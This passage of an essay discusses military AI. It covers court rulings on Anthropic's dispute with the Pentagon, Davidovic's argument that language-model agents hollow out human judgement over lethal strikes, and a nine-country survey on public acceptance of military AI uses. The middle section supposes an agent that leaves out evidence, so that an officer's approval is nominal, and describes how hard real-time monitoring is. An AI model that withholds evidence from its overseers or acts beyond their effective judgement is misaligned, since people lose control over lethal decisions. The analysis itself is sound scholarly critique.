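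In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon's worry about shutdowns was reasonable. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision. Both cases were about the government's power over a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

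### Approving a strike without having judged it

Davidovic, who works at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that newer software agents, built on language models, could make the requirement of human judgement impossible to meet even when a person approves every strike. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases or drones, checks the results, and repeats these steps until its checks indicate that the goal has been met.

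She identifies four features that make these agents attractive to armies:

- **Initiative:** the agent can send another sensor to look again, and it decides when to consult a person.
- **Interpretation:** it can make sense of drone video, intercepted messages and a patrol's written report together.
- **Goal-directedness:** given an order to keep control of the air over a sector, it sets its own smaller goals and reorders them as things change.
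- **Dynamic memory:** it may remember that tree shade once altered a vehicle's colour, and so accept a less certain identification next time.

Older software could ask for human input at a level of confidence that engineers had fixed beforehand. With these agents, Davidovic argues, even a written rule about when to consult a person needs interpreting, and the language model does the interpreting. Her argument can be set out as follows:

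1. Human judgement over a strike means, at a minimum, that a person's judgement is a key part of the explanation for why that target was hit.
2. The way someone combines and analyses the intelligence largely determines which target is hit.
3. If an agent does this work, it takes over the initiative and interpretation that people used to supply.
4. A person's judgement is then no longer a key part of the explanation.
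5. So these agents, used for this work, can't meet the requirement of human judgement.

Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents. She describes Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, but says there is no public evidence that it relies on them. However, in its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon promises agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

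Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She accepts that people needn't decide at every step, but thinks this judgement is too remote when the agent keeps changing its own plan. Neither the developer's intention nor the commander's would then explain why the agent chose one truck over another.

Critics might also propose that people supervise the agent as it works. She takes this seriously but doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time. Another AI system would have to do the monitoring, and the people supervising that system would judge whether it worked properly, not whether a particular truck was a lawful target.

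The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with the example of a police officer who gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man, but the officer's choice of evidence explains her mistake. Likewise, suppose an agent examines 1,000 vehicles and recommends 20 for attack, and a human officer rejects five. He has exercised some judgement, but he can't catch an error among the other 15 if the agent left out the evidence that would have revealed it.

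The example is persuasive about the prosecutor, but it also shows that people filter evidence for one another. Military analysts have always chosen what a commander sees. Davidovic can answer that an analyst's choice is at least a human judgement, and that someone can ask the analyst to explain it. An agent may leave a record of its steps, but the record may not show why the agent relied on one sensor over another.

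Her fourth step seems too strong, however. She acknowledges that the intentions behind an operation also help to determine its outcome. People set the reported limits on civilian deaths in Gaza, for example, and a commander could keep that part of the judgement even if an agent found all the targets. But he would no longer judge whether a particular truck carries fighters and whether three civilians are standing beside it, and without that he can't apply his limit properly. An army could preserve more human judgement by requiring officers to look at the original evidence for each target, although it would then lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

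Davidovic thinks a ban on these uses is unrealistic. She wants better testing, some fixed safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from a strike. She warns that insisting on a signature where a person can't judge effectively is "window dressing" that distracts from other ways of reducing the danger.

### What people in nine countries accept

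In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested whether the public shares these concerns. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

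| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Works with a person in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

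In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the lowest rating to the system that kills by itself, but the United Kingdom was the only country where that system's average rating, 3.89, fell below the midpoint of the scale, which is 4 (the paper gives it as 3.5). Only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

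The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for more hawkish views on military force. Objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but less strongly than belief in AI's benefits predicted higher support. People who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest some of them may fear falling behind other countries.

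These results suggest that a rule against fully autonomous killing would meet less public resistance than a broad ban on military AI. They can't show whether such killing is right or wrong. A person who approves of a weapon because AI seems useful in general may be mistaken about how well that weapon works. The survey left out people living with the war in Ukraine and had no respondents in Israel, Gaza or Iran. The question described a fully autonomous system destroying "enemy units" on a battlefield, so respondents didn't have to decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable.
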